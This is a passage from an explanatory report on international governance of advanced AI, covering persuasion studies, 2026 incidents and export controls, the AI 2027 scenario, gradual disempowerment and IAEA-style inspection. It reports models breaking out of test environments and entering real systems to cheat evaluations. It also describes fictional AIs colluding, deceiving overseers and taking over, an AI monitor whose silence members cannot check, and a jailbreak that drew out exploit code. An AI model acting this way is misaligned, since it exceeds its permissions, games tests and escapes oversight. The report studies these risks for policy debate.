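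Experiments show that current models can change people's opinions, but not that they can steer diplomats. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But the participants were members of the public with little at stake, whereas a diplomat has instructions from home, colleagues who know the subject and opponents looking for mistakes.

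An AI system that helps delegates draft text may also subtly influence their opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. A delegate who accepts suggested wording is in a similar position, except that other people will go over the text line by line.

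Models also differ in the foreign-policy advice they give. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation noticeably more often than others, and all of them varied their advice by country, often recommending more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. These models are now old, and their answers to set questions may not match the advice they would give in a crisis. Still, if every delegation used the same model, they would all get advice with the same leanings.

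Using several models would help less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. This does not show that models would work together against their users, since they can make the same mistakes without sharing aims.

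The use of AI in diplomacy is hard to measure because governments rarely publish which models their negotiators use. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. UN translators work with software that includes machine translation. Neither case is close to dependence, since Kristersson has human advisers and the translators can correct the software's output.

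### An AI monitor that members cannot check

A body that monitored the world's data centres would collect far more records than its staff could read. It would need an AI to pick out the suspicious ones, and inspectors would look mainly at those. If this worked well for several years, members would have little reason to keep paying people to repeat the AI's work, and the body would lose the staff who knew how to do it. Members might then let the AI act on its own findings, for example by shutting down chips, because a dangerous training run could finish before a committee met.

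From then on, members would know only about violations the AI reported. If it reported none, they could not tell whether none had occurred or the AI had ignored some. An AI that also advised on its own upgrades could influence what replaced it. Members would keep the legal right to switch it off, but they would need a reason to, and most of their information would come from the AI.

Existing uses of AI are easier to check. The IAEA has worked on machine-learning tools that help its inspectors review surveillance footage, but inspectors can still watch the footage themselves. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, went further in September 2025 when he named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement. The government can withdraw that title, and Diella has no authority outside Albania.

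The Hugging Face break-in was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models running with reduced safeguards got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, entered parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and communicated through channels they had no permission to use. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. According to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026), the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation. Willison (2026) adds that they were trying to get its solutions.

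This led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute intentionally gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there. In all these Claude tests, the testers had deliberately left out the model's usual cyber safeguards.

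These incidents show that some models will break into other people's systems to complete a task, and that the people running a test may not know what the models can reach. They do not show an AI seeking political power. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they did in the incidents from its own tests. The rate of one in 23,500 is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because it comes from hacking tests run without the usual safeguards.

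OpenAI's models caused harm while trying only to get a good test score. An AI monitor trained to produce few false alarms might likewise reduce them in ways that made monitoring worse. An AI inspectorate might also miss incidents. When Anthropic used AI agents to search its records, the search missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. The company found a fourth incident, dating from January, only in August, while it was gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Nothing suggests that the agents hid anything. But Anthropic owned the records and was looking for exactly this kind of event, and an international body would usually have less access.

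### Rival powers building one AI to uphold a treaty

Two governments that distrust each other have little reason to believe each other's promises about AI. In theory, they could solve this by jointly designing an AI whose overriding purpose was to enforce their treaty, and then replacing their own systems with it. Inspectors would check that both sides replaced their systems at the same pace. If one government broke the treaty when 30 per cent of its infrastructure ran the new AI, it would have to fight that part of its infrastructure as well as its rival. Once most chips ran the new AI, cheating would be extremely risky for either side.

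In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about invented events. It shows how one event could lead to another, but it is not evidence that any of them will happen. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, use AI to speed up AI research. This leads to an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research. By 2028 it has produced superintelligence, or AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The story branches in late 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model is misaligned and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

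In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. The misaligned model designs a successor that serves its own aims, and senior American officials come to depend on this successor for advice. China offers large concessions for a pause, but the United States refuses because it is winning. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans, and each persuades its own country's military to build new weapons against the other side. In 2029 the AIs propose to end the arms race they have encouraged by having both countries replace them with Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that will supposedly want both nations to flourish. International monitors oversee the replacement, but Consensus-1 serves the aims of the two AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

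In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down the misaligned model and develops new ones whose reasoning people can read at first. These eventually lead to an aligned superintelligence, but China's AI is still misaligned. At a summit in June 2028, the AIs steer both sides of the negotiations through the American delegates' earpieces and the Chinese delegates' special laptops. The Americans warn that the Chinese AI is probably misaligned, but the Chinese suspect a trick. Their AI then secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The American AI accepts and tells the White House. The public treaty gives both countries nearly everything they want, but the new AI that enforces it also enforces the secret bargain.

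In both endings, the inspectors do their job and confirm that the chips are being replaced, but they cannot confirm the purpose of the AI running on them, which is what matters. The main difference is that the American AI is loyal to people in the second ending. Even then, the Chinese government signs a treaty without knowing what it contains.

The endings also differ over world government. In the first, national governments keep operating, but the AI has captured them so thoroughly that it needs no world government. In the second, China's AI sabotages the Chinese government's response to protests around 2030, and the government falls. Countries then join a federal world government that carries the UN's name but is obviously under American control. A small group of Americans holds the real power, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether they give it back to the public. This ending is mainly about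 control by one government, but the AI also has some control. Consensus-1 must enforce the treaty even against later orders or attempts to retrain it, so future governments could not repeal the treaty even if the AI worked exactly as instructed.

The story depends on several assumptions:

- **Progress is extremely fast.** AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task within 2027. The authors thought that this could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. Slower progress would give governments more time to test the AIs and to keep people who could manage without them.
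- **One company leads in each country.** AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) questions this for the United States and imagines two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. With more leading AIs, a secret bargain would have to include more parties, any of which could expose it.
- **Someone can make a superintelligence obey a treaty.** The authors accept that this is impossible today, but expect it to be easy once people know how to align superintelligence. In the first ending only the AIs have learned how.
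- **Rival AIs can bargain without their governments finding out.** No incident so far comes close to showing this.
- **Both governments give up the means to stop the new AI.** They replace most of their chips and let AI into their armed forces. A government that kept a large independent force, or the ability to cut the power, would retain some control.

According to the scenario, its first ending would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The scenario does not claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. It expresses less confidence in its second ending, which it says makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment, and it recommends neither ending.

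The AI Futures Project published its recommendation, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains that AIs from rival companies and countries would watch each other and report anything suspicious to people. Rival AIs conspire in *AI 2027*, but the plan would rely on these checks only while AIs were about as capable as the best people, and would postpone building a superintelligence until later.

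Even this plan eventually gives AIs the final say over some decisions. Around 2040, governments would hand AIs what the plan calls the "sovereignty layer", once they were very certain that the AIs were aligned. Presidents would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. People would have to judge the AIs correctly before the handover, because they might not get a second chance. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the authors worry most about a harmful AI design that gets past every safeguard. One of them conceded in an online discussion of *AI 2040* that making AIs philosophically competent enough for this role "may be very difficult".

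### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI plotting to take it. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems cannot run without people. Workers produce the goods, citizens pay the taxes, and officials and soldiers carry out the orders. If AI did all this better and more cheaply, governments would have less reason to keep people satisfied.

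People could lose influence to AI without anyone wanting it. Companies that insisted on close human supervision of AI would lose business to those that did not, and countries would fear falling behind their rivals. Governments would come to depend on taxes from AI profits. AI would draft laws so complicated that people needed AI to understand them. Elections could continue but decide less and less. People might be richer than ever during much of this, which would make their loss of influence easy to miss. In the worst case, competition from AI could leave them unable to secure even food and land. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such risks systemic, because they can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

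Kulveit and colleagues' argument about economies, cultures and states can be extended to international bodies, which have no voters or taxpayers of their own. If AI replaced a body's staff, national governments would be its main remaining link to people, and that link would last only as long as governments depended on people. The body could therefore continue to meet and vote, with every member's approval, long after its decisions had stopped reflecting what any population wanted.

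Voters could use the state to restrain companies, and states could use an international body to restrain one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence runs in both directions. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and culture. They add that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, those people depend on the state, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Giving this task to an international body could move the problem to an institution even further from voters.

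Others hope that AI will help people keep their influence. Astral Codex Ten describes a future in which voters, politicians and journalists consult trustworthy AI advisers that forecast the effects of policies. Such advisers would address the complaint that AI-run government is too complicated to follow. But people would still need a way to know which advisers to trust, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that reviewing one AI's decisions may require more AI.

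*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. This is a weak point, because people who are losing their jobs can vote to slow AI down while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that a country that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. If they are right, an international agreement to slow down together would be one of the few effective responses, although people could also lose influence over the body that enforced it.

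Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Researchers disagree about whether such income makes countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tracked countries from as far back as 1800 and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when governments took over much of the income that foreign companies had kept.

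If Andersen and Ross are right, governments that left AI profits to many private owners would have more reason to answer to their citizens than governments that collected the profits directly. Likewise, an international body that earned its own income by selling access to advanced AI would have less reason to answer to its members, because it would no longer need their contributions.

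## The case for having no central authority

The simplest way to stop anyone from misusing a powerful international body is not to create one. Some people who hold this view want each country to make its own rules for AI, and fear that a global authority would lead to tyranny. Others want control of advanced AI to stay spread among several companies and many owners, so that nobody can dominate. A government could take the first position without the second, by rejecting all global rules but letting one company take over its home market.

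### National sovereignty

The United States is the most powerful defender of national sovereignty over AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected global governance of AI on its behalf at the Security Council in September 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, he argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, which increases the danger of "tyranny and conquest". He developed the argument in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that preoccupation with risk gives officials an excuse to centralise power in the name of safety, which makes "tyrannical control" more likely (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

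Kratsios also had economic reasons. He thinks that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that the world wasted the promise of nuclear power in a similar way. He supports national laws that protect children, workers and intellectual property, and regulation of particular uses of AI. He told his audience that AI governance "must be local", and that international efforts were either symbolic or deprived countries of self-determination.

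Kratsios gave no example of a safety body that became tyrannical. The Bustani and UNSCOM affairs would have supported his case better than anything in either speech, although in both the United States was the country that took advantage of an international body.

Washington also has strategic reasons to oppose a central authority. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained about China's growing influence over international governance efforts. CSIS explains that an executive order the same month aimed to keep the United States dominant by spreading American technology, standards and governance models around the world. Countries that rejected global rules might therefore end up with American ones through the products they bought.

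Other governments share this concern for sovereignty but reach different conclusions. At the Security Council, Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that the world needed a global framework because a few countries and companies had so much power over everyone else. Russia objected to the Security Council handling AI because, it said, Western states were overrepresented there and might write rules that protected their technological lead. But it supported a coordinating role for the UN as a whole, where every country can take part.

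### Washington's position since September 2026

The United States has not changed its position on global rules, though it has become more willing to talk to China. In September 2026 President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Xi visited Washington the same month, and the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. But by 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

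On 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has repeatedly warned that such rules could hold the country back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Xi used the same meeting to urge the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States does accept some international arrangements. Four days before Trump's remarks, it signed a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reported.

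At home, the Trump administration relies largely on AI companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general). They promised internal controls, a safety team, outside audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes him describing the approach as "self-policing".

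### The fear of a tyranny that never ends

The economist Bryan Caplan made a more careful argument against world government in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to control every part of people's lives, and those of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China changed after their founding leaders died and later leaders lost faith in the system. Free countries nearby made this loss of faith more likely, because leaders and citizens could see that people there lived better. They also gave dissidents somewhere to go.

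A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, so nobody could defeat it from outside, flee it or compare it with anything better. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of such a government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand. The argument does not depend on that number, because if a world government became tyrannical even once, people might never get a chance to correct the mistake.

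Caplan's argument is strongest against a body with its own police and army. An inspectorate that visits data centres would leave national governments and their rivalries in place, so his argument would apply in full only if the inspectorate gained far more power. He also assumes that countries will remain independent if nobody creates a world government. That assumption could be wrong if AI let one country overpower the rest.

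The investor Peter Thiel worries that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said that people's default answer to any existential risk was global government, and that controlling AI in this way would mean monitoring everyone's computers. He said the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Such fear can help governments acquire lasting powers, as happened with Resolution 1373 after the September 2001 attacks, but that has no bearing on whether a particular warning about AI is true. Douthat pointed out that a ruler like the one Thiel described might use the tools Thiel was helping to build. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces.

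Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, takes the dangers of AI more seriously than Kratsios, who told the Security Council that "so-called existential risk" was an ideological fixation. Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and that people might use AI to develop biological weapons. He still opposes most AI regulation. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he feared locking in "some suboptimal dynamic" and so bringing about the world people were trying to avoid. He argues that governments in a democracy are meant to react to what the public wants.

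Ball was discussing regulation in general, but his fear of lock-in applies even more to a treaty, which is harder to repeal than a national law. Waiting to react makes sense if the first serious accident is small enough to learn from, but if it might be irreversible, waiting also risks lock-in. Wiblin, who interviewed him, says Ball also worries about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies come to be worth $50 trillion. National sovereignty alone does not address that problem, because a company of that size could be more powerful than most governments.

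### How Washington made an American model unavailable worldwide

A country that relies on American AI to avoid global rules may only be replacing one foreign authority with another. In June 2026, the US government showed how much power it has over such a country.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

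The government learned of the Amazon report and reacted on Friday 12 June. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The order barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

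Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It tested the Amazon technique on other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if the conclusion is right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable without keeping this ability from them. Anthropic did not deny that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process, set out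 in law and based on technical evidence.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

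The US government attached conditions when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards. Foreign governments took no part in these decisions, although their citizens also use the models. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

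OpenAI had a milder experience. Under pressure from the administration, it first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, then released them to the public on 9 July after officials agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

Nothing suggests that the US government was trying to control other countries. It gave a security reason, and Americans lost access too, though only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If the company learns to verify nationality, a future order could cut off everyone except Americans. The government acted in one evening and needed no treaty, vote or international secretariat.

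Kratsios had offered a partial answer in New Delhi four months earlier. He said that American companies would build AI infrastructure in partner countries and that "it's yours". A country that runs an openly available model on its own computers would still have it after an order like the one in June. Its access would be less secure if it rented a model in an American data centre, as Fable's users did, or if it needed new American chips. Kratsios also said that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms were outside the United States, so many people abroad depend on services that Washington can interrupt.

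Defenders of sovereignty can also reply that a global regulator would be worse. In June, foreign users could turn to another supplier, as India did when it lost American nuclear fuel. A regulator with authority over every developer could have left them without any supplier, which is a good reason to limit what it could order. This argument helps less with the choices countries face now. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) argues that those choices are narrowing for states with little capacity of their own, as American, Chinese and UN-led models of governance compete for their support.

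### Open Global Investment

If dependence on one government is the problem, spreading control of the technology might help more than leaving each government to make its own rules. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes doing this through share ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments all over the world would buy their shares. The companies would follow their home government's rules, and that government would promise not to seize them. Bostrom considers today's arrangements a rough approximation of this model. He offers it as an option to compare with others, without great confidence that it is best.

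Shareholders would receive part of the profits and could vote on how the company was run. A foreign government could buy shares for its citizens, perhaps up to 20 per cent of the company for any one country, and could regulate the company's products on its own territory. Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, if everyone has the same, to 1, if one person has everything. If Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for global share ownership is slightly lower, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

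That comparison is about money more than control. Bostrom suggests that a company might issue some shares with one vote each and others with 1,000, which might go to founders. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1 per cent of the total, their holders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and wants votes spread widely, but the example shows how a company could have millions of foreign owners and still be controlled by a handful of people.

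The model would restrain the host government in several ways:

- **Law.** The company would use the legal devices that multinationals already use to make seizure difficult and expensive. The host would promise in laws or treaties not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.
- **Self-interest.** Rich and influential people in the host country would own shares, so they would lose money if the government seized the company.
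- **Location.** Some of the data centres would be abroad. If the host broke its promises, other governments could seize the ones on their territory.
- **Shared switches.** Several governments might together be able to disable important AI hardware remotely, provided that enough of them agreed.

Foreign hosts could seize or copy the model themselves. A shared switch needs a rule for how many governments must agree, which would make it a small central authority.

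Expropriation remains the most serious weakness. Bostrom notes that American defence companies protect themselves by lobbying and by spreading their factories across important political districts. But an AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs. It could also be enormously profitable and vital to national security, which would give politicians strong reasons to take it over. They might break an earlier promise not to do so once the company was the most powerful organisation in the country.

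A government can control a company without seizing it. Bostrom predicted in 2025 that a host might restrict sales of advanced AI abroad, and the June order did so without affecting anyone's shares. Bove reports that earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. American law already lets the government block foreign investments or restrict foreign investors' votes on security grounds. Foreign shareholders would thus have the least power when they most needed their votes. They would keep their share of the profits, which is more than they would get from a purely American project, but the money would not replace a service their country had come to depend on.

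Rapid progress would add to the host's influence. Bostrom expects that ordinary regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so officials might have to work inside the company or join a board that oversees it continuously. This would improve supervision, but also give the host early knowledge of the technology and a direct say in decisions that other countries could influence only as shareholders.

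### Can several developers restrain a race?

A single AGI developer could still be widely owned. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be many AGI companies or just one, which governments might help by handicapping its competitors and letting it buy them. People who want to disperse power have to prefer many companies. Competition gives customers alternatives and lets companies find faults in one another's products, as Amazon did with Fable. But it requires the other companies to keep up with the leader, which Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) treats as only one of several possibilities.

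However, competition also puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Bostrom concedes that if one company decides against a harmful but profitable product, another may supply it. He counts this as an argument for having very few developers.

Bostrom had earlier studied the problem with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their mathematical model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's care is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The variable *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team dislikes losing. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

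Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses care *s*, the runner-up can overtake by reducing its own care to just below *s* − *d*, which is then its chance of a safe victory. If the runner-up holds back, the leader wins safely with probability *s*, but the runner-up values that outcome at only 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of hostility. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *d* is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. The most care the leader can take without giving it a reason is therefore *s* = *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. This limit is higher when the lead is bigger or hostility is lower.

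Adding teams tends to shrink the leader's margin over second place. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. When teams are fully hostile (*e* = 1), these are also the chances of avoiding disaster. If *e* falls to one half, five teams have about the same chance as two fully hostile ones. This is the strongest argument for Bostrom's proposal as a remedy for racing, because rivals who own shares in one another's companies lose less by coming second. The model leaves out courts, regulators and customers, all of which can reward care, so its numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not predictions.

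Companies can also agree on common standards. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. This could help companies and governments react consistently. But the scheme is voluntary, like the White House accord, and Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

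A national government could remove much of the domestic pressure to cut corners by imposing such rules on every company in its territory, but it could not impose them on foreign competitors. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September does not yet give either country a way to check on the other.

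## The case for a shared agency with limited powers

Many governments worry about American or Chinese control of AI and think an international body would protect them from it. A small country cannot test a frontier model by itself or investigate an accident inside a foreign company. Small countries also had no say in June, when an order from Washington made two models unavailable everywhere. As a member of an agency, a small country could see test results, vote on rules and demand reasons for a restriction. Supporters mostly want to keep the agency's powers narrow, so that anyone who captured it would gain little. But those limits might also leave it too weak to restrain the United States or China.

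### The Støre and Stubb call

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal in the name of 22 leaders. They pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. The Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out three demands:

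- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that call for extra precautions.

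The signatories at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but nobody from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India or Japan. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Leaders from 31 countries attended an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). Two days later PYMNTS reported in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that experts from interested states will now study possible international mechanisms.

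The leaders left most of the hard choices open, including who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold and what states could do once they had met. "Enabling" verification could mean sending inspectors or merely publishing test methods. Membership, voting and funding are also undecided, although they largely determine what a powerful member can get from an agency. It would be hard to turn an agency against anyone if it could only call meetings. Abuse would be much easier if those meetings could order shutdowns, particularly if one government supplied all the evidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

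A former chief of staff at the OECD, writing in IPS Journal, wants the institution to have compulsory risk registers, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. But many governments would have nobody suitable to send to it, according to the same article. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members send officials who do roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the existing ones cannot investigate or punish companies. Governments without suitable officials might rely on advice from the companies or from larger members.

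In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries also called for an international oversight body, with more specific measures. They wanted developers to test models under independent supervision and without access to outside networks, and they wanted a register of serious security incidents that would eventually become public. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology at the European Commission, considered the EU's own AI law sufficient. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, called the incidents engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential threat. A public register would be useful even if LeCun is right, and it would give small countries information without giving anyone the power to issue orders.

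### An inspectorate like the atomic energy agency

Supporters of inspections often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the chemical weapons inspectorate from 2010 to 2018, argue more generally that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026).

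The IAEA's safeguards work much like an audit. Under the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors check these declarations by counting and weighing items, taking samples, and leaving seals and cameras behind. They aim to detect in time if a country diverts roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Iraq's secret programme, which inspectors had missed before the 1991 Gulf War, showed that checking declared material was not enough. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access at shorter notice, and most countries have since accepted it.

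Inspectors cannot punish anyone. They report to the agency's director, who informs its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can find a country in breach by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. It must then report the breach to the UN Security Council. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The Board had reported North Korea in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

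This division of labour is the model's main protection against domination. Someone who captured the inspectorate could produce a false report, but would still need a majority on the Board and at least nine votes on the Council to turn it into sanctions. However, the model favours the strongest countries. The five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which civilian sites, if any, to open to inspectors, and they also hold vetoes on the Council. If an AI agency copied both features, it could inspect nearly every country except the United States and China, the two that matter most.

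The treaty banning chemical weapons shows that governments can agree on equal duties. The United States and Russia had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under international inspection, like everyone else. Even so, the United States was able to get José Bustani dismissed as head of the inspectorate.

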